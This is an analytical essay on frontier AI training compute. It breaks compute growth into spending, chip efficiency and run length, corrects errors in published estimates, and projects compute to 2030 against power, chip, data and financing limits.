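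GPT-5 is better evidence that something changed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run was very likely smaller than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a little over five months earlier. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Every earlier numbered GPT model had used far more compute than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern of hundredfold increases. Growth of 5× a year from GPT-4 gives almost the same number. GPT-5 therefore probably used at most a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted.

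Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until about 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which they learn to predict text, as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new methods matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with older methods. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and differs between benchmarks.

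OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the problems to train on and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors to release something.

This suggests a real slowdown in the growth of final training runs at OpenAI, one leading developer, but it doesn't mean the company used less computing overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

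Training compute for the best models had also stopped growing as fast as it did for the largest ones. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, which is growth of at most 1.6× a year. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by 56. Epoch AI cites Llama 4 Behemoth as a model that used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals, although Epoch AI's own table puts Behemoth at only 2.5 times.

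Epoch AI expected the slowdown to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers could scale up reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and scaling it further would then take about as much compute as scaling up the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. A year later, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which came out before the prediction.

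The figure of 5× a year is a measurement for the largest known language models from 2020 to about mid-2025, and an assumption after that. The missing data could bias it either way. Developers may have trained much larger models without saying so, or several may have kept their final runs small, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The hardware for a run on the old trend exists. Colossus 2, with its 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could do 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten weeks at 40 percent utilisation.

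## Separating better chips from more spending and longer runs

Larger budgets, which paid for more chips and longer runs, account for most of the fivefold annual growth in training compute since 2020, and better chips for the rest. Two formulas help to work out how much each contributed. The first is the formula for estimating compute from hardware, and the second uses money instead of chips:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration

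training compute = spending × computation per dollar

Both formulas are true by definition. For example, training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $50 million by Epoch AI's estimate, which works out to 7.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Multiplying that ratio by the cost necessarily gives the original compute.

Because the quantities multiply, their growth factors multiply too. If a developer uses twice as many chips and each is 1.5 times as fast, training compute triples.

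### A quarter from better chips

Epoch AI's dashboard puts growth in training costs at 3.5× a year and growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49×. Their product is 5.2, close to the measured growth of 5× a year. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which we can divide into shares:

ln 3.5 + ln 1.49 = 1.25 + 0.40 = 1.65

Better chips therefore account for 0.40 / 1.65, or 24 percent of the growth, and spending for 76 percent.

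The shares of compute growth due to spending and better chips are calculated with logarithms because the two factors multiply. Spending grows by 250 percent a year and performance per dollar by 49 percent, which adds up to 299 percent, but compute grows by 422 percent. Shares based on ordinary percentages would also depend on the period. Better chips alone would produce 12 percent of the total increase over one year, but only 0.2 percent over five. Their logarithmic share is 24 percent in both cases.

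The near-match between 5.2 and 5 is partly luck. The training compute figure covers the years since 2020 and the chip figure covers 2023 to 2025, while the dashboard gives no period for the cost figure. Epoch AI's interval for chip improvement runs from 36 to 66 percent a year, so better chips would account for between 19 and 31 percent of fivefold growth in training compute.

Epoch AI's estimates for individual models offer another check. Costs are in 2023 dollars.

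| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 1,600-fold, while cost grew 250-fold and computation per dollar grew 6.5-fold. Computation per dollar again accounts for a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The costs have only one significant digit, so rounding alone could put the share anywhere from 20 to 30 percent. Cost grew 2.9-fold per year and computation per dollar grew 1.44-fold, both a little below the dashboard's figures.

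Other rows of the same table are much less reliable. The table lists ViT-G/14, a Google image-recognition model from 2021, at 5.8 × 10²² FLOP for $4,000. That is about 14 times as much computation per dollar as Grok 4 got four years later, which is very unlikely to be correct.

### What the cost of a run includes

A developer usually keeps its chips after a training run, so charging their whole price to one model would overstate the cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, instead count the value that the hardware loses during the run. They assume that hardware loses value as better chips appear, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip keeps about 72 percent of its value after one year. For a run much shorter than a year, the hardware cost is approximately:

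cost = value of the hardware at the start × duration in years × 0.14 × ln 10

Suppose a chip, with its share of the server and network, is worth $40,000 when a 90-day run begins. The run costs about $3,200 for that chip, or 8 percent of its value, plus electricity. A run twice as long on the same chips costs about twice as much. Spending measured this way therefore rises with both cluster size and run length.

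Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the training run cost $40 million, including energy. The purchase price affects who can afford to enter the field, but a model's profitability depends partly on the cost of the run.

Both numbers leave out some of what a developer spends on a model. With experiments included, the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 was about $90 million. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of total development cost.

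Across 41 frontier models released from late 2015 to 2023, the cost of the final training run grew 2.4× a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimating costs from cloud rental prices gives growth of 2.5× a year, although the individual costs are about twice as high. Without models trained on Google's own chips (TPUs), growth was 3.0× a year.

Estimates of spending growth, and therefore of hardware's share of compute growth, depend heavily on how Google's chips are treated. Training compute for frontier models grew about 4.2× a year after 2018. If spending grew 2.4× a year, computation per dollar grew 1.75× a year, which is 39 percent of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. If spending grew 3.0× a year, computation per dollar grew 1.4× a year, or 23 percent of the total.

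Google did not sell TPUs in those years, so Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of each generation by averaging an estimated production cost with the price of a comparable GPU. They got about $5,000 a chip, roughly half the GPU price. The lower growth in costs may therefore be partly because Google avoided paying another company's profit margin. The 23 percent is probably a better guide to how much the chips themselves improved, though it is based on only 22 models.

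The 1.49× figure has the same weakness. Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay. At those prices, Google's TPU v6e gave about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025, so a shift in spending towards Google's chips would raise the average.

To estimate that computation per dollar grows 1.49× a year, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the number format, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. Estimates of training compute count both equally. If developers moved from 16 to 8 bits over five years, they would gain another 15 percent a year in FLOP per dollar. That would raise the growth rate to 1.71× a year, which would account for a third of the fivefold annual growth in training compute.

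Epoch AI estimates that over ten years, more efficient hardware cut the power needed for a given rate of computation 12-fold, and that shorter number formats cut it another 8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, shorter formats accounted for 46 percent of the combined gain.

### More chips, faster chips or longer runs

Epoch AI has also measured the parts of the physical formula by fitting separate trends to the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the length of the run. It used 63 models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest at their release. The ranges span the 10th to the 90th percentile.

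| Part | Annual factor | Range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Duration | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6, while training compute for these models grew 4.2× a year. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since developers disclose different details for different models. Among models for which it had all three numbers, their product grew 4.3× a year.

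Utilisation, the remaining part of the formula, seems to have changed little. Epoch AI had estimates for 22 models and found that utilisation grew about 1.1× a year, with no growth at the lower end of the interval. If included, utilisation would account for about 7 percent of the total growth.

The order of the parts is less certain than the table suggests, because the ranges for chips and duration overlap. Among the five largest models at each date, the number of chips accounts for 48 percent. If the period starts in 2017, peak speed grows 1.6× a year, because chips improve in steps and the slightly earlier start includes one more step.

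The 27 percent for chip speed and the 24 percent for performance per dollar measure different things, so the first doesn't confirm the second, even though they are close. If a new chip is twice as fast and costs twice as much, the extra computation counts as a hardware improvement in the physical formula but as higher spending in the financial one.

Estimates of how fast training runs have lengthened also differ. Epoch AI finds that duration has grown 1.4× a year since 2020 for the five largest language models at each date, somewhat slower than the 1.53× above. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to longer runs, but its own figures imply a smaller share. Training compute grew 4.8× a year, and it would have grown 3.2× a year if every run had lasted a year. Longer runs therefore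 contributed a factor of 1.5 a year, or 26 percent of the growth on a log scale. If duration grew 1.4× a year, the share is 21 percent. A share of one third fits the longer period since 2018.

The two formulas can be combined by using the purchase price of the hardware instead of the cost of the run:

training compute = purchase price × peak speed per dollar × utilisation × duration

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the purchase price of the hardware behind frontier models grew 2.5× a year. If utilisation stays constant, the growth divides as follows:

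| Part | Annual factor | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Larger hardware purchases | 2.5 | 55% |
| Better performance per dollar | 1.49 | 24% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 20% |
| All three | 5.2 | 100% |

Multiplying the 2.5× growth in purchases by the 1.4× growth in run length gives 3.5×, the same as the dashboard's growth in training costs. The data don't justify reading much into this close match, because the purchase prices end in 2023, when the chip data begin. In an earlier check of this kind, Cottier and colleagues divided their 2.4× growth in costs by 1.2× growth in training time and got 2.0× growth in purchases, compared with 2.5× from direct measurement. They attributed the difference to having different models in each dataset.

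### What a modern training run would have cost in 1946

The recent data can't show how much today's training runs depend on earlier hardware improvements. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* prices the same 10²⁶ FLOP on machines from three periods to estimate this. Claude Shannon founded information theory and described statistical prediction of English text in 1948. Anthropic has not published the compute for its Claude Opus models, so 10²⁶ is only a round number, but it cancels out in the ratios between the three costs.

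For ENIAC, the calculation goes like this:

1. The machine cost $487,000 to build. Running it for nine years at 150 kilowatts and 2 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $237,000.
2. Multiplying the total by 16.93 for inflation gives about $12.2 million in 2026 dollars.
3. At 500 operations per second for nine years without a pause, ENIAC does 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations.
4. Each operation costs about 0.009 cents, so 10²⁶ of them cost $8.6 × 10²¹, which MIT FutureTech rounds to 9 × 10²¹.

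The 2012 calculation uses Titan, an American supercomputer that cost $97 million and drew 8,200 kilowatts. At a quarter of its peak speed, it would do 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations in seven years. The inputs give a cost of $8.5 billion for the run. The appendix gives no inflation factor for Titan, but a factor of about 1.4 would bring that to the stated $12 billion. For today's cost, MIT FutureTech assumes that an H100 rents for $1.50 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, which gives $105 million.

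The job would take about 700 trillion ENIACs nine years, 67 Titans seven years, or 8,000 H100s one year.

MIT FutureTech reports that cost fell 719 trillion-fold from ENIAC to Titan. Its inputs give 8.6 × 10²¹ / 1.2 × 10¹⁰, or about 719 billion, so the published figure is a thousand times too high. The reported 114-fold fall from Titan to the H100 is correct.

The error also affects other comparisons. The fall in cost before 2012 was about 6 billion times as large as the fall afterwards, not 6 trillion times. MIT FutureTech also concludes that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment between 1946 and 2012, but the corrected ratio is only 1.7.

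Correcting the arithmetic seems to leave little support for the claim that hardware dominated before 2012. MIT FutureTech's investment figures also appear to have a problem, because they closely match the growth rates of training compute. Across notable machine-learning models, the figures have investment growing 1.5× a year before 2012 and 4.3× a year afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute grew 1.48× a year before 2010, and it has grown 4.1 to 4.7× a year since then.

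Training compute already includes the effect of better hardware, so comparing it with hardware efficiency counts the hardware twice. To get spending, we have to divide the growth in compute by the growth in computation per dollar:

| Period | Growth in compute | Growth in computation per dollar | Implied growth in spending per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–2012 | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 7.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.6 |
| 2012–2026 | 7.4 × 10⁸ | 114 | 6.5 million |

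As annual logarithmic rates, the same figures are:

| Period | Compute | Computation per dollar | Spending per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–2012 | 41% | 41% | −1% |
| 2012–2026 | 146% | 34% | 112% |

On these numbers, better hardware accounts for nearly all of the growth before 2012 and 23 percent of it since then. MIT FutureTech's conclusion therefore holds despite both errors, but its description of recent efficiency gains as minimal does not, because computation per dollar grew almost as fast after 2012 as before. The main change was that developers began to roughly triple their spending per run each year.

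A 6.5 million-fold increase in spending is consistent with estimated training costs. AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP would have cost about $56 at Titan's price. Multiplying that by 6.5 million gives about $370 million, which is in the range of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

The finding that spending was flat before 2012 is much less certain. It extends a trend fitted to 19 systems, the earliest from 1952. Over 66 years, a small change in the growth rate has a large effect. Sevilla and colleagues' interval for the doubling time is 17 to 29 months, which means spending per run could have grown about 150-fold or fallen by a factor of more than 4,000. Even at the fastest growth in compute within that interval, hardware would account for 85 percent of the growth.

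The choice of machines probably makes the hardware share since 2012 too high. Titan's speed is for 64-bit numbers, while the H100's is for 16-bit numbers. At the H100's 64-bit peak, the run would cost about $1.6 billion today, only about eight times less than on Titan. Much of the 114-fold gain therefore came from changing the number format. Supercomputers also tend to cost more per unit of speed than smaller machines, so a careful buyer in 2012 could probably have got the same speed for less than Titan's price.

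The ENIAC figure is off in the other direction, because it assumes the machine never stopped. If the machine had worked only half the time, the run would have cost twice as much, but a factor of two is small next to 700 billion.

### Was hardware the constraint?

MIT FutureTech argues that hardware efficiency was the limiting factor for AI for 70 years. Researchers had many of the basic ideas early. Shannon had described text prediction, Rosenblatt had built the perceptron and discussed networks with several layers, and early versions of the method now used to train such networks appeared long before it came into general use in the 1980s. In a 1990 review of thirty years of neural networks, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that slow computers kept the networks small. MIT FutureTech adds that large collections of digital text also depended on cheap computers, because people had to write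 and store the text on them.

The argument is hard to dispute for the 1940s. The run would have cost 70 million times the world's annual output, and even a thousandfold improvement in algorithms would have left it unaffordable.

In the years just before the boom, knowledge and confidence limited training runs at least as much as the price of computing did. At Titan's price, GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP would have cost about $37 million in 2012. A large company or a government could have paid that, but nobody tried. Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, until 2017, and in 2012 there was little evidence that such a large run would be worth the money.

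### If spending stopped growing

Cheap computing was still necessary for the training runs that followed. At Titan's price for computing, Grok 4's training run would have cost about $60 billion instead of $500 million. At the price OpenAI paid for the computing to train GPT-3, it would have cost $3.2 billion.

But better chips alone would not have produced anything like Grok 4. In 2025, a developer with GPT-3's $2 million budget could have bought about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at Grok 4's price per FLOP. That is six times GPT-3's compute, but only a tenth of GPT-4's.

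If the cost of the largest runs stopped rising, training compute would therefore grow only as fast as computation per dollar. At 1.49× a year, it would double every 21 months, almost exactly the pace before 2010, and a tenfold increase would take 5.8 years instead of 1.4. If costs rose more slowly than they do now, doubling each year, compute would still grow 3× a year.

Future growth in training compute also depends on which factor levels off. If developers stopped buying larger clusters but kept making runs 1.4 times as long each year, compute would grow about 2.1× a year until runs reached their longest practical length.

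Total spending on computing showed no sign of levelling off in late 2026. Anthropic's was rising 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. These totals are only loose evidence about the size of training runs, because they also cover experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that final runs made up only about 12 percent of 2025 research compute spending at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, excluding its video models.

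The rate of hardware improvement might also change if spending stopped growing. Chip makers pay for new designs and factories out of their sales, so weaker demand could make chips improve more slowly. Weaker demand could also lower prices, since Nvidia earns a high margin on each chip, and performance per dollar would then rise faster for a while.

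## Projecting training compute to 2030 and beyond

The largest known training run, for Grok 4 in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The simplest forecast multiplies that number by the same factor every year:

compute after t years = 5 × 10²⁶ × gᵗ

The table does this for three values of g. Five is the past trend for language models, and 1.5 is about what better chips would deliver if spending per run stopped growing. The costs are projected from the $500 million estimate for Grok 4, assuming a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year as the year before.

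| Growth per year | 2028 (FLOP) | 2030 (FLOP) | 2035 (FLOP) | Cost of the 2030 run | Cost of the 2035 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 4.9 × 10³³ | $210 billion | $90 trillion |
| 3× | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 3.0 × 10³¹ | $17 billion | $550 billion |
| 1.5× | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 × 10²⁸ | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

The projections depend far more on the growth rate than on the starting point. By 2030 the highest and lowest differ by a factor of 400, while a threefold error in the estimate of Grok 4's training compute would change each by only a factor of three. All three projections already exceed the compute of the largest known training run, which is still Grok 4's.

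### An error band for chip costs

A forecast needs a range as well as a central value. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide that range should be for the cost of a technology. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

In an ordinary straight-line fit, a bad year has no effect on later years, because the next point is expected back on the line. In a random walk every shock is permanent. The forecast therefore starts from the latest cost instead of the fitted line, and its error grows with time:

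standard error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term under the root comes from future shocks, and the second from the error in the estimated drift. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the past data, which is roughly the case when the 2020–2025 trend in training compute is extended to 2030.

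Farmer and Lafond collected cost data on 66 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, beer and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. From each past date, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because years of fast improvement tended to follow one another. Real errors are probably somewhat larger still, because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 using the full record, which made technologies that stopped improving more likely to be excluded.

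Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. In logarithmic terms, transistor costs fell 50 percent a year with shocks of 24 percentage points, computer memory costs fell 45 percent with shocks of 38 points, and PVC plastic costs fell 7 percent with shocks of 6 points. Across the sample, the size of the shocks, K, was about 2 percentage points plus 0.76 times the annual rate of improvement.

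By that relation, K should be about 0.32 for AI chips, whose performance per dollar has grown at a logarithmic rate of 40 percent a year. If we generously assume that the drift is estimated from twenty years of data, the formula gives a standard error of 0.81 for a five-year forecast. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises it to 1.06. The central forecast is that a dollar will buy 7.3 times as much performance in five years, with a 95 percent range of 0.9 to 59 times and a middle two-thirds range of 2.5 to 21 times. Epoch AI's interval for the trend itself, compounded over five years, gives a range of only 4.7 to 12.6 times because it leaves out future shocks.

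The same kind of band would be misleading for training compute, because part of its growth comes from spending. Chip costs fall through many separate improvements by many firms, so we can reasonably treat the surprises as random. But a handful of executives decide how much to spend on the largest training runs, and they watch each other and the same investors. Spending also cannot exceed world output, whereas a random walk has no upper limit. In Farmer and Lafond's exploratory work, production also strayed from exponential growth more systematically than cost did. It is more useful to ask what could stop the growth in spending.

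### A warning from 2022

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated the cost of continuing OpenAI's trend, in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months. At the rates Google charged for its chips, a training run that kept up with the trend would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021. The cost would pass that of finding the Higgs boson ($13 billion) in May 2023 and US GDP in June 2026. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP in May 2027.

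Chips would run out even sooner. By the end of 2025, training a single model would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years. If the chip supply were ten times larger than estimated, this would happen one year later.

The dates barely move because the time to reach a limit depends on its logarithm:

years left = ln(limit / current level) / ln g

At OpenAI's rate, a limit ten times higher is less than a year further away.

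Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break within two or three years. If it had continued to July 2025, it would have required about a thousand times as much compute as Grok 4 used. They also expected progress to rely much more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, but the compute used in the largest training run still grew 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Even if one growth rate can't last, compute may keep growing at a slower rate that is still affordable.

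### What Epoch AI thought possible by 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024, examined a slower trend of 4× a year. It estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow in 2030 and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | 3× line (1.2 × 10²⁹) | 5× line (1.6 × 10³⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
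| Power at one site, 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | within range | above it |
| Power across many sites, 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | within range | near the top |
| Chips, 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | near the bottom | within range |
| Data, 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | within range | within range |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | below it | below it |

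Training compute must now grow slightly faster than originally assumed to meet the 2030 forecast. If the record was still 5 × 10²⁶ in November 2026, it would have to grow 4.3× a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030.

### Power

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, whose cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. By 2030, chips might be 4 times as energy-efficient, using 8-bit numbers would double that efficiency, and runs might last 3 times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. By the same arithmetic, a run on the 3× line would need 3.4 gigawatts and one on the 5× line about 44, which is more than the capacity of all US data centres in 2024.

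In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputer had grown 2.5× a year, while its hardware cost had grown 1.9× and its power needs 2.0×. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, which cost about $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts of power. If these trends continue, the leading supercomputer in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts.

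The power projection has been about right so far. Doubling every year from 300 megawatts gives about 950 megawatts in November 2026, and Epoch AI describes the largest data centres in that month as approaching a gigawatt. Computing power has grown slightly faster than projected. Colossus has about 300,000 H100-equivalents and the largest site now has 1.5 million, which is growth of at least 2.6× a year.

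Plans for the next two years suggest slower growth. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so many of the sites that will open by early 2028 are already known. The largest that Epoch AI names is Meta's Hyperion, which is expected to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If Meta devoted the whole site to one training run for six months at 40 percent utilisation, the run could use about 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would mean growth of 3.6× a year since Grok 4. Training in 8-bit numbers or across several sites would allow a larger run. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and Epoch AI's 2024 study found that neither the delay nor the capacity of the links between sites was likely to be the main obstacle.

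### Chips

Besides silicon, AI chips need fast memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor, and both are scarce. Epoch AI expected the supply of these to let the number of chips grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. The computing power of chips sold has since grown 2.5× a year. If each chip became 1.41 times as fast each year, the number of chips grew by about 77 percent a year, which is within that range.

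Whether there will be enough chips for a given run in 2030 depends on total spending. The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, two-thirds of them that year. On the 5× line, a six-month run in 2030 would need about 250 million. There are two simple cases:

- If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the world will own about 870 million by the end of 2029, and the run would take 29 percent of them.
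- If spending stays at its 2026 level and only the chips improve, the world will own about 290 million, and the run would take nearly nine-tenths.

A training run on the 3× line would need about 20 million chips, or 7 percent of the supply even in the second case. A developer could therefore stay on the 3× line mostly by committing a modest share of the world's chips, but staying on the 5× line would require the whole industry to keep growing quickly.

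### Longer runs

Epoch AI projects that training runs will reach a year in length in about March 2029 if they keep getting longer at the recent rate. Its 90 percent interval runs from February 2028 to November 2030, and it also gives a wider one, from 2026 to 2036. If runs stopped getting longer at that point, growth in training compute would fall to about 3.2× a year.

The reason for a limit is that waiting pays. Suppose a developer wants the best model by a fixed date, and the useful work its resources can do per day grows at a logarithmic rate r, thanks to better chips, better methods and larger budgets. A run of T years has to start T years earlier, with the resources of that time. The useful work done by the deadline is proportional to:

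T × e^(−rT)

This is greatest when T = 1/r. If resources improve 3.2-fold a year, r is 1.16 and the best length is about ten months. If they improve 7.4-fold, the best length is six months, which is the limit in Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario. If only chip prices improved, at 1.49× a year, it would be two and a half years. A slowdown in spending would therefore make longer runs worthwhile, and these would partly offset the slowdown, though only once. A developer under pressure from competitors may be unwilling to wait that long for a new model.

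### Data

For a model that uses all its parameters, a common rule from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The number of parameters is then D/20, where D is the number of tokens, and the usual formula becomes:

training compute = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Training compute grows with the square of the amount of data, so data needs rise more slowly than compute. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run in 2030 would need about 640 trillion tokens if compute grows 3× a year, and about 2,300 trillion if it grows 5× a year.

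Mixture-of-experts models need far more training data than dense models. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay on the limits of scaling, estimates that a model that activates one thirty-second of its parameters at a time might train best on 240 tokens per active parameter. A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then need 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest datasets developers have disclosed contain up to 40 trillion.

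AI developers can train on the same text more than once. In one experiment the essay cites, repeating data about five times was nearly as good as having five times as much data, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. A reader of the essay objected that the experiment used datasets of under a trillion tokens. Very large collections already contain the same ideas many times, so repeating them may be worth less.

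Epoch AI thought images, audio and video might triple the supply of training data. Reinforcement learning also avoids part of the shortage because the model generates its own attempts. A lack of text is therefore likely to limit pre-training before it limits the total compute in a run. The essay expresses doubt that reinforcement learning can usefully absorb so much compute, since the public evidence at the time covered only modest amounts of such training.

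### Money

Training costs can't keep growing at the recent rate for long. A training run on the 5× line would cost $90 trillion in 2035 and more than world GDP in 2036. MIT FutureTech's simple extrapolation of spending passes world GDP by 2040, which supports the same conclusion even if the dates differ by several years.

The hardware for a training run has to be bought before the run and costs several times as much. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the leading training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and that the 2026 one, in Abilene, Texas, would cost $22–28 billion. At that rate of growth, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The author considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and thinks the 2030 figure would require AI to be far more capable and profitable than it is now.

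If budgets then stopped growing, the 2,000-fold increase that the essay projects from 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years to repeat. Another reader replied that chip makers' profits would shrink too. The author answered that cutting these profits might save about 60 percent of a system's cost. That is a one-time gain equal to less than three years of normal progress.

Budgets could also grow in line with the economy. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* forecast that compute would then take much longer than 20 months to double. With 3 percent economic growth and chips improving at their recent rate, compute would double about every 19 months, so the forecast now looks too pessimistic about chips.

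### Taking a larger share

The leading developers can also increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking capacity from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15 percent of the AI computing power in operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent. Even with the AI laboratories within Google and Meta included, the total was probably below half. The rest ran recommendation systems, image generators and smaller developers' models, among other things.

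OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's illustration starts with two firms that hold 20 percent between them and keep growing at 4× while the world grows at 3×:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The share doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3), or 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to two and a half. It reaches 40 percent around the end of 2028 and 80 percent in less than five years. No firm can hold more than 100 percent, so the growth of the leading developers has to fall towards that of total production before the share reaches that limit.

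The date depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If the world's stock grew 2.5× a year, as recent chip sales have, the share would double in about 18 months. Doubling would take longer if the two firms' growth also slowed, and OpenAI's plans for 2027 imply somewhat slower growth in power capacity.

In one such transfer, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. This gave Anthropic more computing power without requiring anyone to make more chips. Other capacity is harder to get, because customers have reserved much of it under long contracts.

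Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the total supply of computing power, theirs can grow 4× a year only if the total does too. Chips improve about 1.49× a year, so spending would have to rise 2.7× a year. Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion of capital spending on AI in 2027. Spending would then reach $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is about 15 percent of the world's present annual output. Epoch AI concludes that this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

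### Could AI pay for it?

Those who expect scaling to continue reply that AI revenue is rising quickly enough to fund it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

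Demand also seems to exceed supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens grows about 10× a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3 to 4×. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that nearly $700 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 would not buy enough computing, partly because some of it pays for future capacity.

This reply works only for the next couple of years. Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in 2025, and two more years at that rate would take it from $45 billion to $4.5 trillion, nearly 4 percent of world output. A third such year would be impossible without a much larger economy.

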